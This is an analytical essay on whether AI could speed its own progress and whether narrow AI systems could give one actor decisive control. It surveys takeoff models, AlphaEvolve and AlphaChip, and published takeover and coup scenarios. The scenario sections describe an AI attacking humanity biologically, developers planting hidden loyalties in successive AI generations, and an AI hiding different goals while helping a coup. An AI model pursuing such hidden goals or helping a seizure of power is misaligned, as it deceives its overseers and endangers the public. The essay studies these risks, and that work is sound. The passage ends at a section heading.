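Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, has developed several models of how AI could speed up AI progress. His 2023 model included investment, chip design and the gradual automation of research. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Only the software loop can run without new hardware.

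Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate this loop with a constant number of chips. The simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. They guess that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–24, with a median of 8. The speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold partly because extra labour has diminishing returns and partly because the number of chips available for experiments doesn't increase. With their median exponent on labour of 0.3, 900 times the labour makes progress about 7.7 times as fast (900^0.3).

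Progress after this jump depends on λ/β. The best data Davidson and Houlden found came from computer vision, where each doubling in the number of researchers accompanied 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. After several adjustments, they settled on a median of 1.2 for AI software in general, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress would speed up further after the initial jump.

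At the median this acceleration is quite gentle. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, each doubling of A makes growth 3.5% faster. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, growth would be only 41% faster than just after the jump, or less if software was approaching its physical limits. Most of the speed in the median case therefore comes from suddenly having 900 times as much labour. If weaker tools had arrived first and already made the easier improvements, the jump would be smaller. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual arrival and say their broad conclusion still held.

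Davidson and Houlden's model gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would take place within one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They assume that software has produced half of recent progress and better-equipped training runs the other half, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

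Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from two growth rates. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which gives a ratio of 1. That ratio is not very secure, because other estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from a factor of 1.5, for the first stage of training small models, to a factor of 10, for the whole process. With the same growth in inputs, these would give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1.

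Their ratio of 1 also covers all inputs, including chips, whereas Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 holds chips constant. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour makes up half of research effort, so their median would be 2.4 if every input grew. By the same conversion, the ratio of 1 falls to 0.5 when chips are constant, and progress would slow down after full automation. The two papers' estimates therefore differ by a factor of 2.4 rather than 1.2.

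Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop already sustains its own acceleration, with people still doing much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On their central estimates, the loop would sustain itself if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so research would have had to become about 11 times as productive to meet the condition. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is too high.

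The condition is much easier to meet if software is really improving tenfold a year. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point. A genuine fourfold gain would meet it, but a twofold gain, at about 4%, would not. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to be worth more as AI improves, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a number that works like k in a nuclear chain reaction. When the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The paper notes that fast progress alone is not evidence that the number is above 1, since the progress may come from more chips and more staff. The number could also pass 1 before anybody noticed an acceleration.

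### Computing power for experiments

Testing an idea for a better training method usually means training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the shortage of computing power as one of the strongest objections to the software loop. If every advance needs large experiments, extra thinking may eventually stop helping.

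The disagreement is about how well labour can substitute for chips. For instance, AI researchers might design smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones earlier. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which gives the same kind of formula as the one used above for the 2.5-fold gain from coding. If labour and chips have equal weight, 900 times as much labour with the same chips is equivalent to 30 times as much of both.

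An elasticity of 0.5 leads to a different formula:

research effort = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K),

where L and K are labour and computing power relative to today. This has the same form as Amdahl's law. With K unchanged, multiplying L by 900 doesn't quite double research effort. If we keep the rest of Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, software progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast instead of 7.7, and even a million times as much labour would add almost nothing to that. The loop would stop almost as soon as it began.

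Existing evidence doesn't settle which elasticity is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden also draw on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the effect of very abundant labour. The answers implied that progress would be 10 to 28 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.5. But none of the researchers surveyed has worked in a laboratory with anything like 900 times the usual labour.

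A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the Alignment Forum version of the Forethought note, objected to the way people use these formulas. The commenter imagined a world with as many chips as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary one. It seems obvious that a normal research staff would do far better than Bob with the same chips. Yet somebody in that world could choose a low elasticity, take Bob's situation as the starting point, and conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers would hardly speed up progress.

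The formula gives this result because it assumes that labour and chips start out well balanced. The commenter says that would be an astonishing coincidence at AI companies today, given that computing power has been growing much faster than labour. I think this is a strong objection to the claim that progress could at most double, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. If companies have far more chips than their staff can use well, the ceiling may just be much higher.

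Chips could also limit progress later, when a company trains a full-sized model with its new methods. There is evidence that many past software improvements worked best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computation T multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms A, whichever is smaller. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. After that, a loop that kept producing better algorithms would not increase capability until the company had more chips.

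World AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This creates another loop, but a slower one, because factories, power supplies and data centres have to be built. A software loop too weak to accelerate with a constant number of chips could still accelerate as part of this larger loop.

### The automated coder

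*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of the research-tool route. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research in stages. The first major milestone is a superhuman coder. The group's later forecasts use a similar but slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder". An automated coder is so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

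The automated coder is close to the narrow system in our example, and the people who defined it don't expect it to produce a fast takeoff by itself. Davidson and Houlden report that, in the original analysis, a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast, while a superhuman AI researcher would make it 417 times as fast. Much of the difference is research taste, the skill of choosing what to study and which experiments to run. The coder may still be important because it speeds up the remaining work needed to build the researcher.

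*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August revision, adds a simple way to forecast the milestone. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes coding at leading companies twice as fast, a multiplier of 2. He expects the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1 to double every five months, and thinks the milestone corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The excess would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which shortens in the group's full model as coding nears full automation.

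The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the project's estimate was 70–90%, but it had changed some of the measures, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the project expects the automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo says that a pace of 60% would mean early 2028. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible.

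*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, and it is impressive that they have been this close, even if its authors did the grading. But the speed-up of AI research, the measure that matters most for the loop, was well behind the others. Part of the gap exists because the authors now think AI was helping less at the start of the scenario than they had believed. The general pace of progress is therefore weaker evidence about the later part of the scenario, in which the loop drives most of the progress.

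The August revision also adds training time, which the group's earlier model left out. A better training algorithm doesn't improve the AI researchers that are already running, so the company has to train new ones before it benefits. With training time included, takeoff is somewhat slower and a very fast one is less likely. To allow for delays that nobody has thought of, one of the forecasters also gives a 25% probability to a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

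## The case that a narrow system could give one actor control

A company that used research tools to build better AI than anyone else would still have to turn that AI into power over other people. In the direct-control route, the owner of a narrow system tries to gain power with what the system can already do. Several of the writers who developed this idea were thinking of an AI that seeks power for itself, so some of their reasoning has to change when a person is seeking power instead.

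### Gaining power before improving AI

Early discussions of AI takeover usually assumed that an intelligence explosion would come first. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) pointed out that many of the arguments for danger don't need one. AlexMennen tried to work out how an AI could take over without one, and argued that this would happen if the AI got far enough ahead of humanity at shaping the world before it got far enough ahead of human researchers at creating AI.

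AlexMennen claims only that AI could plausibly become able to take power before it can program AI well. Tasks that are equally hard for people can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so we can't assume that programming AI will be the easier of the two. An AI might notice a weakness that no human would think of, or be so good at some branch of engineering that it could build machines that outcompete people, although it would first need the materials. He added that AI couldn't yet program AI well, which was true in 2017. Coding is now one of the main ways AI helps its developers, so his order of events looks less likely for general systems than it did then. This doesn't apply to a narrow system, because a program that can only find software flaws will never start an intelligence explosion, however good it becomes.

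An AI that could build a more capable successor might also choose not to, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. AlexMennen thinks this is more likely if the AI has no explicit description of its own goals to pass on. Similarly, a government that didn't trust general AI might prefer to seek power with narrow systems it could control.

AlexMennen expects an AI that skips the intelligence explosion to have a less decisive advantage over everyone else and a higher chance of failing. He also thinks people would have a better chance of seeing the danger in advance and containing it, because the AI's abilities wouldn't rise so suddenly.

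### Attack and defence in one field

Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI seeking such an advantage needs some offensive capability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it. Superiority in one field might be enough. In his example, an AI is better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, but only moderately good at production and logistics. After its attack devastates human society, it builds up its own infrastructure with drone factories it bought legally and takes over abandoned facilities.

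The AI needs a smaller edge if attack is easier than defence. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks that attackers usually benefit from new technology first because they adapt faster and ignore laws and bureaucracy. An attacker also needs only one success, so even if a defender stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

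One successful attack is enough only if it does lasting harm. If a company breaks into a rival's network, the rival can repair it and carry on. Nobody could undo an attack that killed tens of millions of people, even if the attacker had no way to rule the survivors. Schneier thinks society has mostly survived because attackers couldn't do enough damage to destroy it, and he worries that technology may change this.

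Ruling people takes more than the ability to kill them. Sotala says that a destructive plan must include the ability to rebuild, because an AI that depended on electricity from human-run power plants would gain little by killing the people who ran them. He makes an exception for an AI that expects people to destroy it and has little to lose. Sotala also notes, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, that narrow systems often need major changes or a complete redesign before they can do a new task. The AI in his biological example is not very narrow, because besides its one exceptional skill, it must be able to buy and run factories and replace whatever human society used to provide.

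A human owner could leave these ordinary jobs to other people, and so could use a much narrower system. But people are vulnerable to their own weapons. Sotala points out that states generally avoid using engineered pandemics because the disease could easily spread back to them, which might not worry an AI with no biological parts. He also argues that an AI's goals affect how capable it has to be, since one that cares about living people must find a less destructive way to win, which may take more sophisticated abilities.

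The same is true of an owner who wants to govern a country. A small advantage might be enough in fields such as biological attack, but in those fields the owner could easily destroy what he or she wanted to control. Sotala's example ends with the AI in control, though possibly nobody would be if a person carried out the same attack.

### A plan for an intelligence service

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin applies the argument to states. He assumes that a self-improving superintelligence cannot be made safe, and that somebody will make an unsafe one unless they are stopped. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI nanny" that would watch over the world and delay superintelligence. But that nanny would itself be superintelligent, and Turchin thinks it would be just as hard to control. He asks whether a state could do this with narrow systems instead.

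Turchin counts many kinds of systems as narrow AI. Some get their power from large amounts of data, such as surveillance programs that find patterns in records about people, or simulations that predict how a population will behave. Others are better than people at a limited problem, such as breaking codes, planning moves in a strategic game, controlling drones or designing weapons. He also includes tools that make a group of people more intelligent, for example by combining their forecasts. His best historical example is the bombe, the machine Alan Turing designed to help break the German Enigma cipher. It did only one job, but it gave the Allies a great advantage in information over Germany.

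Turchin's most ambitious suggestion is that narrow AI could let a country win a nuclear war with little damage to itself. If the country could show convincingly that it could disarm its opponent, it might not have to fight. He compares this to Go, in which the side with the better program wins. But he doubts that anyone could build a good enough model of the world without general AI, and he relies more on an information advantage, in which one side knows its opponents' secrets and keeps its own.

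A commenter on AlexMennen's post gave an example of why the comparison with Go is difficult. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses computer models to analyse conflicts, and believes they outperform people once somebody has built the model. He proposed a treaty under which Israel and the Palestinians would share their revenue from tourism. The rules of Go list every possible move in advance, but a game-playing program wouldn't find this treaty unless a person had already thought of it and put it into the game.

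Turchin thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear power is the most likely to get a decisive advantage from narrow AI, and he considers the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Chinese government the top candidates. Such a service would have large stores of data, powerful computers, experienced researchers and the backing of a nuclear-armed state. By his figures, the NSA had about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion, while Google had 72,000 employees. An intelligence service can also use everything other researchers publish without publishing its own results, so he concludes that it would always be ahead of public knowledge.

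That was a reasonable guess about cryptography, where a commenter who had worked in the field said that people generally considered the NSA 20–30 years ahead of public research. But the commenter had no reason to think the same about AI, since the agency had mainly recruited pure mathematicians, not the engineers that AI requires. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Secret systems don't appear in public rankings, so we can't rule them out. Still, an intelligence service now seems more likely to get its best AI from a company than to develop it first.

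In Turchin's plan, a state that got far enough ahead would secure its advantage and then use it to take over the world. It would set up a global "AI police" to watch for unauthorised AI research and other sources of catastrophe, and would either ban advanced AI or allow it to develop slowly. The plan covers the whole world because a ban would fail if one country could build superintelligence in secret, and Turchin thinks the rivalry between the United States and China makes a voluntary agreement unlikely. A state that won through surveillance could use the same systems for policing, but one that won with a nuclear strategy program would have to develop other systems very quickly.

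Turchin doesn't recommend this plan, which he calls dangerous and possibly immoral. He would prefer a United Nations committee on global risks. A state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and a successful takeover could lead to a corrupt or totalitarian world government. He also expects that anyone who tried to take over would more likely be a nationalist than someone worried about superintelligence. He still concludes that narrow AI could be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence.

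Turchin describes the advantage as decisive in his abstract, but he later places most of his examples in Sotala's weaker category of major advantages. He thinks that a decisive advantage would require several kinds of narrow system working together, and that only the United States and China have the resources for this. Even then, the advantage might last no more than a year.

The state might also not know that it had an advantage. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s but became unsure of it in 1947, when the Soviet Union vaguely claimed that the secret of the bomb was no longer secret. A state would therefore have to find out what its rivals could do before it acted, and Turchin sees this as another reason to expect an intelligence service to be first. Codebreaking provides some of this knowledge. The Allies could infer that Germany had no codebreaking machine as good as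 theirs, because Germany would otherwise have switched to harder codes.

These limits make each other worse. If the advantage lasts a year and the state spends eight months making sure of it, only four months remain to disarm every rival and set up worldwide surveillance. The plan also needs much that no narrow system provides, including nuclear weapons, thousands of skilled staff and a government that can coordinate them. In this version the state ends up in control, and it must already be one of the world's most powerful.

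### Persuasion and control by an ideology

Turchin suggests that a takeover using AI has in some sense already happened, because Cambridge Analytica used data about voters to influence the 2016 American presidential election. This is a weak example. When the company worked for Ted Cruz earlier in the same election, its psychological models proved unreliable, according to a former Cruz aide and another consultant. In one early test, more than half of the Oklahomans it had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate.

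In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the timelines forecast discussed in the last section, made a more careful case about persuasion. He described programs that work out which messages are effective, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots that change people's minds, and coaches that advise a user what to say to a particular person. He thought these tools could become much better well before general AI, and that weak versions of most of them already existed.

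Defences against persuasion improve too, but Kokotajlo thought persuasion tools might improve faster. Language models were advancing quickly, and they made it easy to measure something like a person's ideology, so developers could train a system directly to change it. The system could also learn from millions of conversations, while past propagandists had to wait much longer to see what worked.

The improvements needn't be large. One of his examples is a tool that raises a message's replication rate by 10%. If each recipient passes the message on to 10% more people than before, the 25th round will reach about 11 times as many new people as it would have otherwise (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). This assumes that the audience doesn't run out and that competing messages don't also improve.

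Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and a moderate decline in how well society reasons. He doubted that the tools would improve suddenly or even massively, though he hadn't ruled out more extreme outcomes. He gave a 5% probability that the problem was more important than AI alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend.

In his account, ideological groups use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Larger groups have more money and data, so they get better tools, which probably leads to fewer and more powerful ideologies. Whoever owns the tools gains money and influence, but the owners may also use the tools on themselves and become less able to change their minds, in which case the ideology is in control more than any person is.

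A commenter suggested that the number of ideologies might instead stay about the same, with each becoming harder to leave. People would then find it harder to cooperate, but no group would control the others.

The original title of Kokotajlo's post included the phrase "AI takeover without AGI or agency". When the same commenter asked why, he said the phrase had been a mistake, though he still thought it could describe an extreme case. In his example, some people program a persuasion tool to make its users want as many paperclips as possible, try it on themselves as a joke, and are so persuaded that they keep using it and set out to conquer the world. People would do all the planning and fighting, but for a purpose that came from the tool's settings. He called this very unrealistic and thought people were much more likely to use such tools to strengthen their existing beliefs.

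Another commenter thought that any change in how people discuss things can change which values spread, so the problem wasn't about AI at all. This commenter cared about how quickly persuasion improves compared with the other skills that shape the future. Kokotajlo agreed that the subject was really ideologies, but thought persuasion tools deserved special attention because they would strengthen ideologies and were already arriving.

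### Doing without soldiers and officials

Anyone who wants to seize a country has to win over the people who run it, or at least stop them from resisting. Davidson and colleagues examine what would happen if AI could replace these people. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose army and administration consisted of machines would only need to control the machines. Strikes might have no effect after the coup, and the leader could replace even the people who had helped carry it out.

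The leader might get this obedience openly, by insisting that government AI follow his or her personal orders. The head of an AI company could get it secretly, by having the company's systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would then pass it on to later ones. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person who eventually attempts a coup initially wants only a moderate amount of power.

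Most of this requires AI that is far from narrow. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and cyber operations, and can control robots to do physical work. They expect the largest AI company to have enough chips in 2030 for about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each comparable to a human worker. A program that excels in only one field could not provide such a workforce, but some ways of seizing power require less of the AI than others.

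| Way of seizing power | What the AI has to do | Could a narrow system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader uses an automated army | Fight and follow orders without human soldiers | Partly: it could control weapons, but people would have to supply and repair them |
| An attacker takes over the army's automated systems | Find weaknesses in many systems at once | Yes, if the army is already automated |
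| A developer hides a loyalty in military AI | Conceal its purpose, pass tests and recognise when to act | Only in a crude form that testers could more easily find |
| A company secretly builds an army | Design weapons, run factories and replace the staff | No |
| An elected leader removes the checks on his or her power | Watch opponents, spread propaganda and replace officials | Partly: it could help with surveillance and propaganda, but couldn't replace most officials |

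An attack on the army's own systems is closest to our earlier example of a company that is superhuman at finding software flaws. Davidson and colleagues admit that taking over enough systems at once may seem implausible. They reply that the attacker might have much better cyber capabilities than anyone else, and that the systems might share flaws if one developer's AI had designed most of them. The attacker also wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the attackers could keep other forces from intervening.

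A narrow system is enough for this attack because other people have already built an army that can fight without soldiers. The same attack on an army of people could cause a lot of confusion, but it wouldn't give the attacker any troops. Davidson and colleagues think military systems in 2025 weren't autonomous or widespread enough for such a coup.

Narrow tools could also help with an ordinary coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A surveillance program might do the work of several hundred officials, which would make the plot easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about the plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. With 500 people involved, the chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1%, but with 50 people it is about 61%. These figures are invented, and the remaining 50 might be the people most likely to object. Still, a tool can make a coup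 considerably easier without replacing everyone.

To prevent a monopoly, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their capabilities with several independent groups. Sotala's argument about attack and defence is a reason for caution, because if one successful attack could be catastrophic, every additional group with the capability adds to the danger. Davidson and colleagues would therefore vary access by field, sharing strategic advice widely but giving strong cyber capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems. They would keep military research in fewer hands, with several government bodies overseeing it.

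A successful coup would put one person or a small group in control of a country. Control of the world would require a further step, and Davidson and colleagues' argument for it relies on very rapid AI development giving that country extreme dominance over all others. The new rulers could also lose power to their own AI if it had hidden different goals and helped with the coup only to advance them. A narrow tool without goals wouldn't do this, but rulers who relied on such tools would still need people for most of the work of government.

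## Whether the important skills arrive in narrow systems or general ones

The research-tool and direct-control routes both assume that a system can have a decisive skill without much general ability. Chess engines show that this is possible in a board game, but skill at chess doesn't give anyone power. A better test is whether specialised systems have contributed much to AI development, and whether they still outperform general models at that kind of work.

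### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, a user first supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a scorer, a second program that gives any version of the first one a mark. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

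1. It takes a promising program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The scorer runs the new version, usually on easy tests first, so that bad versions don't use up much computing time.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score, where it may become the starting point for later changes.

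*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the scorer determining which survive. The database mostly favours high-scoring programs but also keeps some unusual ones, because a slightly worse approach may lead to something better.

Automatic scoring is essential because most proposals are no good. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 is an improvement. After 5,000 proposals, the chance of at least one improvement is over 99%. A computer might score them all in a few days, but a person who needed an hour for each would take about two and a half years of full-time work. Automatic scoring also catches the language model's mistakes, since a program that doesn't work scores badly however convincing it looks.

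Some goals are easy to score. If a mathematician wants the largest possible network with a certain property, a program can check for the property and count the points. Nobody can write a similar program to score what an AI laboratory should study next. Novikov and colleagues accept that AlphaEvolve can't do tasks that require people to run experiments by hand. It can use a language model to grade vaguer qualities, such as how simple a program is, but the result is then only as reliable as the model's judgement.

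Even when a goal can be scored, it may be hard to choose the right score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A scorer that rewards only speed, for instance, might favour a program that skips part of the calculation.

### What AlphaEvolve has done for AI development

AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to AI development is a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one common operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers, when Google trains its Gemini models. It cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes to search for the rule and the other half to test it. The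 new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The two figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%, because of the limit on partial speed-ups discussed earlier.

We can compare the 1% with how quickly training runs grow. The computing power that goes into the largest runs has been rising about fivefold a year. A run that needs 1% less time gets 1/0.99 times as much done with the same chips, and growth at that rate produces the same gain in

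ln(1/0.99) / ln 5 ≈ 0.0062 years,

or a little over two days. It would take about 160 separate savings of this size to match one year of growth. That doesn't make the saving worthless, since 1% of a very expensive training run is a lot of money, but it is a long way from a takeoff.

Google also uses a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processor is half idle. The new rule, which is only a few lines long, makes this happen less often and recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important operation in a language model by 32%, though this was for running a trained model, not for training one. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs), but the ordinary design software caught the same problem later in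 the process.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more for the research-tool route. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut work on kernels from several months to days, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the reduction as weeks to days. Engineers who finish sooner can work on other bottlenecks or test more designs.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the project, reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs. The system had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and the largest gains in training speed it reports were at other companies. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain was probably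 this large because fewer engineers had already worked on that model than on Gemini.

Most of these figures come from the company that built AlphaEvolve and now sells it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who is sceptical of many claims about the system, found the improvements at Google impressive but thought there was too little information to judge them. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he asked how much human time and computing power each result had required, including the failures. Without those numbers, we can't tell how much cheaper AlphaEvolve was than hiring more engineers. Other companies have still found the approach worth copying. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta, which writes kernels for its content recommendation models.

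### The dispute over AI chip design

AlphaChip is a much narrower system than AlphaEvolve. It arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory, in a step called macro placement. It puts the blocks on a grid one at a time, and a separate method then fills in the smaller parts. AlphaChip learns from a score for each finished layout, which is based on wire length and how crowded the chip is. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its developers at Google reported that it could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as one by human experts.

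Other researchers doubted this, partly because Google hadn't released all of the data and code. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* criticises the paper for leaving out critical steps of the method. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) quotes two of the developers replying that chips with AlphaChip's layouts were already running in Google's data centres. When a team of chip researchers reported poor results from the method, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) answered in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the team hadn't run it as published and had, among other things, skipped the training on earlier chips and used too little computing power.

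The same team then repeated its tests with more computing power, twice the recommended amount of training, more modern chip technology, and the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024. In the current version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), human experts and simulated annealing both still did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, also used far fewer resources.

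This seems to me a good answer to the complaint about the earlier tests, though nobody outside Google can repeat the original experiment exactly. AlphaChip's use in real products shows that its layouts work, but not that they are better than what Google could have got from other software. The case that AI-designed chips speed up AI progress is therefore weaker than the number of chips in use might suggest. A better layout method also doesn't speed up the factories that make the chips.

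### A general model inside a narrow tool

AlphaEvolve can do only one kind of job, but it uses general language models to propose new code. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. Both models could also write a letter or explain a law.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with AlphaTensor shows what difference this makes. DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor in 2022 and trained it only to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The usual way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include both ordinary numbers and the square root of −1.

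The method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's when applied repeatedly to multiply two 4,096×4,096 matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this AlphaEvolve's most striking achievement, but Davis doubts its practical value. One multiplication of complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the new method may need between 50 and 144 multiplications for real 4×4 matrices. The method also did not contribute to the faster Gemini kernel, which does the same mathematics as before with different tiles.

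AlphaEvolve outperformed AlphaTensor, a specialized system, on the task AlphaTensor was built for, and could also be applied to scheduling and circuits. Davis reports that DeepMind has conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because the company couldn't extend it to other problems.

Novikov and colleagues also tested how much each part of AlphaEvolve contributed. The system did worse at finding matrix methods when it used only a small language model, or when it kept returning to the original program instead of building on earlier improvements. So neither the general model nor the search was enough alone. FunSearch, an earlier version of the idea, used small models trained only on code, gained nothing from larger ones, and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and gets better as the models improve.

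Davis objects to a headline that described AlphaEvolve as general-purpose, because it can only address problems that people can state as code and score automatically. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve is becoming a "general-purpose system". Both descriptions are reasonable, because AlphaEvolve handles a narrow range of tasks but gets much of its skill from a general model. A laboratory with a better general model can therefore build a better version of this narrow tool.

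### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems still outperform general models in some areas. In August 2025, the data-science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general models. OpenAI's o3 won, but the former world champion Magnus Carlsen put its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Stockfish, a specialised chess program, is rated above 3,500. Specialised systems also lead in predicting protein structures. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, extends AlphaFold's approach by also predicting how strongly a potential drug will bind to its target.

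In competition mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones within a year. Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, a version of Gemini earned a gold-medal score working from the ordinary text of the problems, within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning, but it was still far less specialised than the 2024 systems. General models are also being used in research mathematics. In its 2026 update, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had helped solve several problems posed by Paul Erdős, in work with mathematicians including Terence Tao.

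Programming offers a more direct comparison. OpenAI adapted a model to the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and designed a procedure for the contest to choose which answers to submit. The adapted model scored 213 points under the 2024 contest rules, when a gold medal required about 360. OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that o3 later scored 396 on the same problems without any procedure designed for the contest.

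The data probably explains much of the difference between these fields. Chess has exact rules, so a program can practise against itself indefinitely, and a fast search through millions of positions helps more than broad knowledge. Protein prediction depends on databases of sequences and measured structures, which contain information that isn't in ordinary text. Mathematics and programming use many ideas that people have written about at length, and a skill learned on one problem often helps with another.

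If this is right, general models are more likely than specialised ones to become the best at AI research, since most of it consists of code, mathematics and written argument. The same is true of finding software flaws and of persuasion. Protein design and face recognition have their own kinds of data, so a specialised system could stay ahead for longer. Even in these fields, the owner of a general model can connect it to the specialised system, just as o3 would play excellent chess if it could use Stockfish to choose every move.

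### Foundation models and Drexler's services

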